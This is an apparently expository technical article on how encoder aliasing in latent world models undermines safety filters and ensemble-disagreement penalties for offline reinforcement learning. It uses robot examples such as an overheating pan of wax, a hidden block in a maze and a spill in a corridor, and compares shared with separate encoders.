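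To create an estimation gap, they had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72 °C. They trained one Dreamer model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings in which an operator moved the pan up and down. The arm's ordinary controller left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. With infrared images, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

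Kim and colleagues also measured how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y, which is either safe or unsafe. They used mutual information, the amount by which X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Dividing the mutual information between X and Y by H(Y), the uncertainty about Y before seeing X, gives a score between 0 (X reveals nothing about Y) and 1 (X determines Y). For the wax, colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Classifier accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, because most recorded moments were safe and a classifier that always predicts "safe" is usually right.

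A low score does not show whether aliasing arises because the image lacks the information or because the encoder dropped it. The researchers computed the score by fitting a simple classifier to the encoder's output, which gives only a lower bound on the information in the image. In the wax task, the image lacks the information, because a colour camera does not measure temperature and can record at most that some wax has melted.

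A simulation shows how a missing variable can mislead a filter. A vehicle heated up while it stood on a hot disk, but colour images showed burn marks only after it had left. The filter trained on colour images learned to stop the vehicle on the disk, because the images showed no burn marks there, and the heat rose past the limit. The filter with infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The images showed any spill clearly, so colour scored 0.96 on the information measure, but they didn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once. A high score for detecting present danger is weak evidence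 that a model can foresee danger, so Kim and colleagues also test predictions over 16 imagined steps.

They tried a different remedy for each gap. For the wax, they trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still scored only 0.15 on the information measure, and it lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often much earlier than necessary. The model had apparently learned from the extra training that lifting cools the wax, but it still could not determine how hot the wax was.

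For the rice, they adjusted the filter's threshold with conformal calibration, which uses recorded failures to limit how often a filter accepts a new one. They aimed to accept at most about 12% of spills. In the test, the colour-only and touch-equipped systems both spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, though, the touch-equipped system poured in 60% of trials and the colour-only system in 18%. Calibration kept spills rare, but the colour-only robot still couldn't detect what was in the bottle, so it had to refuse most harmless pours too.

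### Why training drops visible objects

An object can be in plain view of the camera and still be missing from the latent. Dreamer's reconstruction loss sums the errors over all pixels. In a 64 by 64 image, a 4 by 4 obstacle covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, so the decoder can still get 99.6% of the image right when the encoder leaves the obstacle out. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes the penalty for neglecting a small but important object as almost negligible under such losses. The reward loss trains the encoder to represent the obstacle only if the obstacle affected the recorded rewards, which it may never have done where operators always steered clear of it.

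In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by shrinking the objects that matter in standard control tasks, for instance reducing the target in a reaching task to a third of its usual size. Their method replaces image reconstruction with a loss that ties the latent to features of the image. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 on the standard tasks and substantially better on those with smaller objects, as one would expect if reconstruction gives small objects little weight. *TaskSense* (2026) also reports that reconstruction-based models perform much worse when the relevant objects fill little of the image.

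In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of how well models understand everyday physics, a ball faded from the reconstructions of the video model Cosmos while it was still visible in the input. The researchers suspect that the ball was too small for the model's image compressor, though they call this speculative.

Removing the decoder does not guarantee a better latent. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, learn by predicting the next latent and never reconstruct the image. Designers prevent total collapse by adding a loss term that keeps the latents spread out. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that the encoder can satisfy both terms perfectly and still discard everything that a controller needs. They do so by constructing an example:

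1. Split the state into a part that settles down by itself and a part that grows unless the controller corrects it, like the tilt of a falling pole. Choose a system in which the settling part evolves independently of the growing part.
2. Let the encoder keep only the settling part. Its next value depends only on its current value and the action, so the predictor makes no error.
3. Rescale the latents so that they follow a standard bell curve in every direction, which is exactly what the second loss term rewards.

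Both terms are now at their minimum, but the latent contains nothing about the growing part, so a controller that reads only this latent cannot stabilise the system. The proof covers linear systems and shows that training allows such a latent, though it may not usually produce one. In a simulated cart-pole system, Toso and colleagues found that ordinary training did misrepresent the unstable direction, and the resulting controller failed to balance the pole.

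*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in terms of actions. If braking and accelerating lead to different places but the encoder maps both places to the same latent, a predictor that always outputs that latent makes no error. Both papers add a loss that requires the robot's actions to be recoverable from the latents. This loss protects information about whatever the actions can change, but not about an obstacle that never moves.

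### Contaminated fibers and a hidden block

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, examined what such an omission costs a safety filter. They call a fiber contaminated for an action u if u is safe from one state on the fiber and hazardous from another. A filter is a function r(z, u) that accepts or refuses the action. On a contaminated fiber it must make a mistake:

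1. Let x and x′ share the latent z, and let u be safe from x but hazardous from x′.
2. The filter receives the same input, (z, u), in both states and so makes the same decision.
3. If it accepts, it lets a hazard through at x′. If it refuses, it blocks a safe action at x.

When the encoder maps two situations to the same latent, every function of the latent and the action gives the same output for both under the same action, however well trained it is. A second encoder that reads the original image can avoid this mistake if the image shows the difference between the situations.

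Contaminated fibers are hard to count in real data because two recorded images almost never get exactly the same latent. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. This is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Suppose one cell holds 60 safe transitions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe transitions and nine hazards. The filter must refuse the second and third cells to refuse all ten hazards. Those cells also contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%.

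The overlap depends on the cell size, which the researchers choose. A single cell would give 100% overlap for any encoder, and a separate cell for every transition would give zero. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell. The absolute value of the overlap therefore means little, but the overlap is useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size.

The comparison used a simulated maze in which a planner pushed a ball towards a goal, with a block in a random place in each episode. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity and two camera images, and only the images showed the block. Each action consisted of five pushes, and the ball braked whenever the filter refused one. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. In 3,000 episodes of random actions, 16.8% of the transitions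 were hazardous.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs. The first put a classifier on the latent of an ordinary world model, the second added the safety labels to the world model's training loss, and the third left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on the safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

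| Measure | World model's latent | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The world model's latent contained almost no information about the block. Moving the block changed the latent by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. In 484 of the 600 pairs, the filter rejected the action in both scenes. In the other 116, it accepted the action in both, including the scene where the ball would hit the block. Calibration kept the average error rate for hazards low because most hazards involved walls, whose positions the filter could infer from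 the ball's position. For hazards that only the camera could reveal, the rate was 15.3%.

This world model already included Toso and colleagues' loss, which makes latents reveal the robot's actions. That loss did not directly reward preserving information about the block, since no push could move it. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, even though the labels depended partly on the block. The separate encoder learned to represent the block from the same images and labels, so the information was recoverable from them.

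Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder's filter reduced these to 6% and 1%. Contacts were similarly rare with the other two filters, but mostly because those filters stopped the ball before it had moved far.

The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the cell size. With half as many latent cells, the overlap was at least 97% for the two world-model latents and 52–54% for the separate encoder. With twice as many, it was 78–86% for the world-model latents and 37% for the separate encoder. However, the evidence comes from a single maze, and the researchers trained each world-model latent only once.

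Measuring the overlap also requires labeled examples of the hazard. If no recorded episode had contained a block, an encoder that ignored blocks would have shown no more overlap than one that retained information about them. The separate encoder would also have had no training signal for representing blocks.

### Differences missing from the training data

If a dataset contains no example of a difference that matters, the loss does not train the encoder to represent it. Researchers who study image classifiers call this feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a network trained to predict labels can discard much of its input and still do well on familiar data. Inputs from outside the training data may then have the same features as training inputs, and a detector that uses only those features cannot distinguish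 them.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, showed that a training loss can actively encourage this. They studied networks whose last stage is a Gaussian process, a predictor that becomes less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. Its loss includes the penalty

log |K + σ²I|

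where K is a table of the similarities between the training examples' features, σ² is the noise level and |·| is the determinant. For two examples with similarity k, the determinant of K is 1 − k², which shrinks to zero as their features become alike. Training can therefore lower the penalty by squeezing features together. The penalty covers only training examples, but a network that flattens whole directions of its input flattens unfamiliar inputs along with them. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the network squashed the plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes landed in the middle of one of them.

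Encoder aliasing can leave a model's uncertainty no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether they were less certain about pictures of house numbers. One version scored 0.498 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though it classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly. Another version, whose features had to change whenever the input changed, scored 0.959. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

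Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a more general account for datasets drawn from one narrow domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. They divide an image x into class features, which determine its label y, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is. The two are independent. They model training as minimising

I(x; z) − β·I(z; y)

The first term penalizes all the information that the features z keep about the image, and the second rewards information about the label. Every training image comes from the same domain, so domain features do not help predict the label. Keeping them raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best solution keeps none. For example, if a network is trained only on tissue images to classify tissue types, the best solution discards the features that identify an image as tissue.

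Yang and colleagues then tested whether classifiers trained on narrow datasets could recognise foreign images such as handwritten digits, street scenes and chest X-rays. They measured the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of foreign ones. For a network trained on colon tissue, a standard detector based on the classifier's confidence wrongly flagged 53%. A detector that used a general-purpose image network, with no training on the tissue images, wrongly flagged almost none. But the general network was worse at spotting unfamiliar types of tissue, so its features had gaps too.

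The theorem describes an encoder that compresses as far as its task allows, but real training often compresses less. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the information in the features, though their results suggest that some of it survived. Another detector, which measures distances between features in the same tissue network, wrongly flagged only 12.5% of familiar images. The features still contained much of the information needed to recognise foreign images, but the classifier's confidence score did not reflect it.

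Unlike these classifiers, a world model such as Dreamer has an encoder that must support the reconstruction of whole images, which Postels and colleagues list among the remedies for feature collapse. But reconstruction only helps preserve what varies in the recorded images. If every recorded floor is flat, the decoder can draw flat floors by default, and the encoder need not encode the floor's shape. In Lu and colleagues' distraction tests, the decoder often filled in the familiar background in this way.

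An encoder may retain a feature even if doing so does not reduce its training loss. For example, an image of a staircase may produce a latent unlike any in the dataset because the edges and shadows of the steps activate the network in unusual combinations. A low training loss does not show whether the encoder will map a new hazard to a familiar latent, since that depends on both the encoder and the hazard.

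## Why agreeing heads leave a dangerous action unpenalised

Suppose an encoder does give a new hazard the latent of a familiar scene. Heads that read only this latent will predict the familiar outcome, and a penalty based on their disagreement will be close to zero. The argument has five premises:

1. The encoder maps the hazardous situation to a latent z that it also gives to many harmless recorded situations.
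2. Each head reads only the latent and the action a, so its inputs are the same in the hazardous situation as in the harmless ones.
3. The heads agree about what follows z and a, because the dataset contains many examples of that pair and every head has trained on them.
4. The penalty depends only on the heads' predictions.
5. In the hazardous situation, the real outcome of the action differs from the recorded outcomes.

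If all five conditions hold, the penalty is near zero where the prediction is badly wrong. Adding more heads would not help, because they would receive the same inputs and fit the same targets as the first five heads.

In LOMPO and Offline DV2, every head receives the image only through the shared encoder, and the penalty is computed only from the heads' predictions. The method depends on the heads' tendency to agree about situations that are well covered by the data. If they kept disagreeing there, the penalty would be high everywhere and give the policy no useful signal. A dangerous action can therefore go unpenalised if the encoder gives the hazard a familiar latent, but whether it does so for a particular hazard is uncertain.

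*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* proves a general version of this limit. If two observations share a latent but the same action leads to different outcomes, no predictor can be accurate on both, even one trained to resist adversarial inputs. An ensemble's agreed prediction can therefore be right for at most one of them. Mootz and colleagues note that their contaminated-fiber argument also covers learned safety values, barrier functions and monitors of model error, if these take only the latent and the action as input. *OOD-RL-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, recommends treating disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty rather than a comprehensive anomaly score.

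### A spill encoded as dry floor

Suppose the delivery robot has a planner that uses the world model to score each possible action before acting. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in which it makes progress, and nothing more once it slips. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so uninterrupted progress is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As in Offline DV2, the planner subtracts λ times the summed squared deviations of the heads' predictions. There are five heads, and λ is 10, Lu and colleagues' default.

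Someone has spilled water in the corridor. The dataset contains no spills, and the encoder maps the wet floor to the same latent as a dry one. For simplicity, we assume each head predicts only the robot's speed after the next step. For driving straight ahead, the heads predict 2.00, 2.01, 1.99, 2.00 and 2.00. The average is 2.00, the squared deviations add up to 0.0002, and the penalty is 0.002.

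In reality the robot will slip. The predicted and real outcomes do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1. Rafailov and colleagues' condition therefore requires a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.9) × 1 = 10, which is 5,000 times the actual penalty. The model overestimates the return by exactly 9, because it predicts 10 while the robot earns 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards. The extra factor γ in *MOPO*'s version of the bound accounts for the difference between 10 and 9.

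The planner could instead turn the robot round. This uses one step without progress, after which the robot can continue by another route, so turning round is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Driving ahead scores 10 − 0.002 = 9.998, counting only the penalty for the current step, so the planner chooses to drive into the water.

*MOPO* advises a larger λ when the uncertainty estimate is too low. Here λ would have to be 50,000 to produce a penalty of 10. But dry floor has the same latent as the spill, so the same penalty would apply to every step on dry floor, where the reward is only 1, and driving anywhere would no longer be worthwhile. No value of λ can make the planner avoid the spill and still use the dry corridor.

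If the encoder gives the spill its own latent, the heads have no training examples at that latent. They might predict 2.0, 3.1, 0.9, 4.0 and 2.5. The average is 2.5 and the squared deviations add up to 5.42, so the penalty is 54.2. Driving ahead now scores −44.2, so the planner turns round.

These five predictions are only an illustration. A separate latent allows the heads to disagree, but they may still extrapolate in the same way. There is also no reason to expect the penalty to match the bound, because the penalty depends on squared differences in speed, the bound measures lost reward, and λ only roughly converts between them.

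### Nearly identical latents

Two images rarely get exactly the same latent, but the argument survives a small difference. Let D(z, a) be the heads' disagreement, and suppose that it is L-Lipschitz in the latent, meaning that moving the latent by a distance d changes D by at most L·d. If z₀ is the latent of the dry floor and z is the latent of the spill, then:

D(z, a) ≤ D(z₀, a) + L·‖z − z₀‖

Suppose L is 5 and the two latents are 0.001 apart. In the spill example, D(z₀, a) is 0.0002, so disagreement on the spill is at most 0.0052 and the penalty is at most 0.052. A large enough penalty would be 10, which requires a disagreement of 1. That is possible only if the encoder places the two latents at least 0.2 apart.

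The constant L depends on how steeply the heads' predictions change with their input. If each head's prediction changes by at most ℓ per unit of latent distance, the gap between two heads changes by at most 2ℓ per unit, since their predictions can move in opposite directions. MOReL measures disagreement as the largest gap between any two members, so its L is 2ℓ.

L can be very large in a deep network, and the inequality then allows heads to respond sharply to a tiny difference between latents. Ordinary training does little to encourage this in a direction along which the recorded latents hardly vary, but it does not prevent it. The inequality is also only an upper limit, so well-separated latents do not guarantee a high penalty.

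The hidden-block experiment of Mootz and colleagues shows how small the difference between two latents can be in a trained encoder. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the position of a block. The table gives the typical distance between the latents of a pair as a fraction of the typical distance between those of hazardous scenes from different pairs.

| Encoder | Distance within a pair | Pairs the filter told apart |
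|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.0012% | 0% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 1.1% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 88% | 86% |

The filter's classifier, when given the world model's latent, produced scores for the two scenes that differed by at most 0.00016. The filter used a single classifier rather than an ensemble, but disagreement among heads has the same limit because it is also a function of the latent and action.

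Sampling can erase a small difference between the encoder's outputs for two inputs. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the encoder outputs probabilities over a set of categories, from which the model samples the stochastic state. If one category has a probability of 0.98 for dry floor and 0.97 for wet floor, the samples will usually be the same, and the later networks will receive identical stochastic states. Vakalis (2026) reports a related loss in DreamerV3 in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. The probabilities contained the current value of the task variable being tested, but readouts from the sampled state, the most likely state and the recurrent state all failed.

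### A bound on the wrong process

*MOPO*'s condition compares the model's predictions with T(s, a), the true distribution over next states. LOMPO's version requires one such distribution for each latent and action. When wet and dry floor share a latent, no single true distribution exists, because the same action has a different distribution over outcomes on each floor.

The heads still learn something definite. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that build a model from merged states. The target of such a model is a weighted mixture:

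T_w(z′ | z, a) = Σₓ w(x) · P(z′ | x, a)

The sum runs over the true states x in the fiber of z. P(z′ | x, a) is the real probability that action a leads from x to a state with latent z′. The weight w(x) is the share of the recorded uses of a at z that occurred in x. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) defines the merged transitions in much the same way, with weights from the dataset's distribution.

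Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 crossings at the latent for dry floor, of which 990 were on dry floor and 10 on wet floor. The robot slipped on every wet crossing and on no dry one. With enough training, each head predicts a 1% chance of slipping, although the real chance is 0% on dry floor and 100% on wet floor. If the dataset contains no wet crossings, each head learns only how dry floor behaves.

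T in the bound can be interpreted in two ways, and neither makes the penalty adequate. If T is the mixture, the heads match it perfectly, so a penalty of zero is admissible. The theorem then holds, but for an imaginary process in which every floor carries a 1% risk of slipping. The real robot always slips on the wet floor and never on the dry one.

If T is instead the distribution for the robot's real state, the penalty has to cover the worst state that shares the latent:

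u(z, a) ≥ r_max/(1 − γ) · sup { D_TV(P(· | x, a), T̂(· | z, a)) : x ∈ Φ⁻¹(z) }

For the wet floor, the distance is 0.99 and the required penalty is 9.9. Since u depends only on z and a, the dry floor gets the same penalty. Disagreement does not measure this worst case, and the learner cannot estimate it from a dataset without wet floors.

The mixture can be misleading even as an average, because its weights reflect the policy that collected the data. Suppose most spills happen near the kitchen and the operators seldom drove there. If a new policy passes the kitchen every day, the floor will be wet much more than 1% of the time at this latent. The heads have no input that would let them adjust for this.

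A dataset can cover the true states well but give very poor coverage once states that the learner cannot tell apart are merged. Jia and colleagues measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy reaches a state and action and how often the dataset contains them. A small coefficient means good coverage. They construct a problem with H steps in which the coefficient grows no faster than H³ for the true states, but exponentially with H for the merged ones. The data needed to estimate the policy's return then grows exponentially too. This is a worst case, and the merging comes from a limited set of candidate value functions, not from an image encoder.

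*MEND (2026)*, a method for detecting and correcting hallucinated latents, still assumes a single true transition for the environment, defined as a distribution given the current latent and action. Its detector scores the predicted next latent. In the spill example, that prediction is an ordinary latent of a robot on dry floor, so a detector of this kind would probably not flag it.

### Recorded data, imagined futures and new images

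Aliasing can defeat the penalty at several stages, and the heads play a different part in each.

| Stage | Where the hazard disappears | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model | The encoder merges recorded spills with dry floor | Falls as the heads learn the same average outcome |
| Imagination | The rollout continues over dry floor where the real corridor is wet | Low, so the policy learns to drive on |
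| Deployment with a planner | A new image of a spill gets the latent of dry floor | Low when the planner computes it |
| Deployment with a trained policy | A new image of a spill gets the latent of dry floor | Absent, because the policy does not compute it |

When the dataset contains merged hazards, more data of the same kind makes the heads more confident in the mixture. Rare slips do slightly increase the noise the heads predict. If a slip reduces the robot's speed from 2 to 0, a 1% chance of slipping produces a standard deviation of about 0.2. *MOPO*'s penalty, which uses the predicted standard deviation, would therefore rise slightly, but by the same amount on wet and dry floor. Disagreement between the heads would stay near zero. In their image-based tests, Lu and colleagues found the average predicted variance uninformative and left it out of the penalty.

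Imagined rollouts take in no new images, so if no recorded corridor was wet, they are unlikely to contain a wet corridor for the heads to penalise. Berger and colleagues use one-step disagreement to measure local uncertainty. It covers only the next transition from a given latent, so it can be low even if an earlier prediction put the rollout in the wrong place. Rollouts can also drift back towards familiar latents, which lowers disagreement.

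The deployed policies of LOMPO and Offline DV2, like Dreamer's, choose actions directly from the latent and compute no penalty. A better encoder alone would therefore not protect a robot running one of them. The encoder might give the spill a latent on which the heads would disagree strongly, but the robot does not run the heads, so the policy would still choose an action from a latent it was not trained on.

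### Memory, unfamiliar actions and harmless merging

Dreamer's latent includes a recurrent memory, which can remove some aliasing because two identical images can have different latents. If the robot passed a wet-floor sign a few seconds earlier, its memory may differ from what it would be in an ordinary corridor, and the heads may respond to the difference. Starre and colleagues note that a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad when observations hide part of the state.

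However, the memory receives images only through the encoder, so if the encoder left the sign out of the latent, the memory lacks it too. If the spill has only just come into view, there was no earlier warning to remember. The LOMPO heads also share one recurrent network, so anything the memory loses is missing for all of them. Vakalis's failed readouts from DreamerV3's recurrent state are another reason for caution, although a more flexible readout might have recovered the information.

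A familiar latent does not make every action familiar, because the heads need many examples of the latent and action together before they agree. *MOPO*'s penalty covers both unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions, and aliasing disables only the protection against unfamiliar states. If nobody ever drove at full speed on dry floor, the heads may disagree about full speed on the spill, and the penalty may stop the robot from trying it.

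But many hazards require no unusual action. Normal driving, which makes up most of the dataset, is enough to cause a slip on a wet floor. The cautious action may be rare in the data. If the operators never drove very slowly along a dry corridor, the heads may disagree about driving that slowly, and the penalty would then push the robot back towards normal speed.

Disagreement may also be an imperfect guide to unfamiliar actions. Vakalis found that it ranked predictions by their error near the training data, but less well further away.

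A confident wrong prediction can have causes other than aliasing. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable (2026)* points out that the encoder, the dynamics model and the decoder can each fail on its own, and that later stages pass on and amplify earlier errors. In the spill example, the encoder fails, while the heads correctly predict what would happen on a dry floor.

Vakalis developed a test that separates missing information from bad prediction. It first checks whether a simple readout can recover a variable from the latents of real observations, then evaluates the model's predictions of that variable. In three world models of a simulated running robot, the readout recovered the robot's speed, but the models' predictions of how actions would change that speed over five steps were worse than predicting no change. The transition model changed the speed wrongly even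 though the latent contained it. Five models of another type did not fail this badly, but their predictions still had larger errors than readouts from the real outcomes.

The same kind of check could help diagnose the spill case. If a readout can distinguish wet from dry floor in the latents, training the heads on examples of spills could correct their predictions. If the latents are identical for wet and dry floor, that training would only change the weights of the mixture, and correcting the predictions would require changing the encoder.

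Finally, merging is often correct, as it was for many of the unfamiliar backgrounds in Lu and colleagues' distraction tests. Starre and colleagues quote a bound on the cost of merging similar states. Suppose that under every action, any two merged states have rewards within η of each other, and that their probabilities of leading to each merged state also differ by at most η. With N merged states in the model, planning in it costs at most:

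(2η + 2γ(N − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²

If η is zero, merging does not reduce the return. With γ = 0.9, 11 merged states and η = 0.001, the limit on the loss is 2, a fifth of the largest possible return. For the spill, η is 1 and the limit is 2,000, which is uninformative because the robot can never lose more than 10.

The encoder might give a new carpet the same latent as the old floor, as it does with the spill. The robot should drive over the carpet normally, so a penalty of 0.002 is appropriate there. The heads produce the same 0.002 for the spill, and nothing in their predictions distinguishes the spill from the carpet.

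## What ensembles with separate encoders can and cannot add

The heads in the spill example agree because they all receive the same wrong latent. If each member of the ensemble had its own encoder, some might encode the water and others miss it, and the disagreement between members would raise the penalty. How much this helps depends on whether separately trained encoders make different mistakes.

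### Shared and independent error

Let eₖ be the error of head k, meaning its prediction minus the true outcome. It has two parts:

eₖ = b + εₖ

The part b is the same for every head. The part εₖ is independent from head to head, with mean zero and variance s². Disagreement compares each prediction with the heads' average, and b cancels in that subtraction. For K heads, with disagreement measured as the sample variance:

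expected disagreement = s²

expected squared error of the average prediction = b² + s²/K

Suppose the shared error b is 3 and the standard deviation s of each head's independent error is 0.1. The expected disagreement is 0.01, while the expected squared error of the average prediction is 9.002 with five heads and 9.0002 with fifty. Adding heads reduces only the 0.002, which comes from the independent errors. If b were zero, disagreement divided by the number of heads K would correctly estimate the squared error of the average, so the underestimate comes entirely from the shared error.

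This shared part is the correlated error. If b averages zero and b² averages B² over many situations, the correlation between two heads' errors is B²/(B² + s²), or about 0.999 for B = 3 and s = 0.1.

Disagreement among the heads measures exactly how much averaging them reduces the expected squared error, but it doesn't measure the error that remains. A single head's expected squared error is 9.01, and the mean squared distance of five heads from their own average is 0.008, so the error of the average is 9.01 − 0.008 = 9.002. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity for classifiers.

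Making the heads more varied does not reveal b either. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* trains each of five heads on its own random resample of the data to encourage different predictions. This can raise s² where data are scarce, but it does not help with the spill, because every resample contains plenty of dry floor.

Separate encoders can make part of b visible as disagreement between models. The error b is the sum c + d, where c is an error that every encoder trained this way would cause, and d varies between encoders with mean zero and variance v². Five models with their own encoders have an expected disagreement of v² + s² and an expected squared error of c² + (v² + s²)/5. In the table, a single model's expected squared error is always 9.01, and only the sources of that error vary.

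| Source of the encoder's error | Disagreement, one shared encoder | Disagreement, five encoders | Squared error of the average, five encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to each encoder (c² = 0, v² = 9) | 0.01 | 9.01 | 1.802 |
| Half and half (c² = 4.5, v² = 4.5) | 0.01 | 4.51 | 5.402 |
| Common to all encoders (c² = 9, v² = 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.002 |

With one shared encoder, the expected squared error is 9.002 in every row. Separate encoders therefore reduce it greatly in the top row but not at all in the bottom one.

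### Uncertainty about the encoder

The same split exists for information. Let θ be the encoder's weights, φ the head's weights, x the observation and Y the predicted outcome. Then:

I(Y; θ, φ | x) = I(Y; θ | x) + I(Y; φ | x, θ)

The left side is the total epistemic uncertainty about the outcome. On the right, the encoder term comes from not knowing which encoder is right, and the head term is what remains once the encoder is fixed. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) derives this split for image networks whose members share a backbone, the large common part that extracts features. The split follows from the chain rule of information and needs no independence assumption. An ensemble on one backbone has only one θ, so it expresses the head term for that θ and none of the encoder term.

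Suppose training is equally likely to produce an encoder that separates wet floor from dry and one that merges them. All heads on the separating encoder predict a slip, and all heads on the merging encoder predict no slip. Before we know which encoder training produced, the two predictions are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The whole bit is in the encoder term, because heads that share an encoder agree. Whichever encoder the robot has, the uncertainty measured from disagreement among its heads is therefore zero.

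The formula does not give the size of either term for a given image. Şuteu and Şerban add the empirical premise that separately trained networks agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones. They then predict that a shared-backbone ensemble will cope with blurred or noisy versions of familiar images, which the backbone still represents, but will be poor at detecting images of a new kind.

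The test used four-member ensembles whose members share every convolution or attention weight. Each member has its own output layer and its own scaling of the shared features, so the members can differ more than ordinary ensemble heads can. The table gives detection scores for networks pretrained on a large image collection and then adapted to CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) or ImageNet (1,000 classes). A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

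| Method | CIFAR-100, similar images | CIFAR-100, very different images | ImageNet, similar images | ImageNet, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.8 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 88.1 |
| Shared backbone | 93.1 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Shared backbone with adapters | 93.2 | 85.7 | 80.9 | 91.8 |
| Four networks trained separately | 93.1 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 90.2 |

The shared-backbone ensemble barely beat a single network and did worse on one test. But on corrupted ImageNet pictures, the gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy stayed below 2% at every severity, while the single network's gap grew from 4.2% to 9.6%. Both results fit the prediction, as does the success of the adapters, small trainable additions inside the backbone that let each member extract slightly different features.

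However, the four separately trained networks all started from the same pretrained weights, so they were not fully independent. The comparison may therefore understate what separate encoders can add.

Results for networks trained from scratch are less consistent. Across three architectures and two datasets, separate networks detected unfamiliar images better in five of six comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. In the sixth, the shared backbone scored 82.6 and the separate networks 67.9. The 67.9 comes from earlier published tables, which also report a confidence gap of 22.9% for that ensemble on ordinary images. In the corruption tests, an ensemble of the same design has a gap of only 5.6% on mildly damaged images, so the 67.9 may come from an unusually poor training run. Şuteu and Şerban offer another explanation for the shared backbone's better results here, which is that members trained from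 scratch help to shape the features they share.

Another design divides one network into members that share no weights. Going from 4 to 16 members made each one so small that accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.9%, yet the detection score rose from 82.3 to 84.2. Such members can apparently keep disagreeing about unfamiliar images even when they become worse at classification.

### Other evidence from image classifiers

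BatchEnsemble is a popular way to build an ensemble that needs little more memory than one network. The members share each layer's weights, and each member multiplies them, entry by entry, by the outer product of two short vectors of its own. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained such ensembles on photographs in ten classes and tested them on pictures of house numbers. Disagreement between members, which is zero when their predictions are identical, averaged 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for separately trained networks.

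In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same answer, even though BatchEnsemble allows its members to change every layer, including those that extract features. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that they used smaller networks and shorter training than the original BatchEnsemble work, which reported stronger results.

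*Divergent Ensemble Networks*, however, shows that sharing a few early layers need not eliminate disagreement. Chandorkar and Kharbanda (2024) let all members share an input layer and one further layer, then gave each its own branch. They trained the network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of letters. The variance among its members was 0.0375, against 0.0406 for a full ensemble, and it ran about five times as fast. But the separate branches did most of the processing, whereas in a world model the shared encoder does nearly all the image processing. The paper also gives no variance for digits, so it is hard to tell how clearly variance separates letters from digits.

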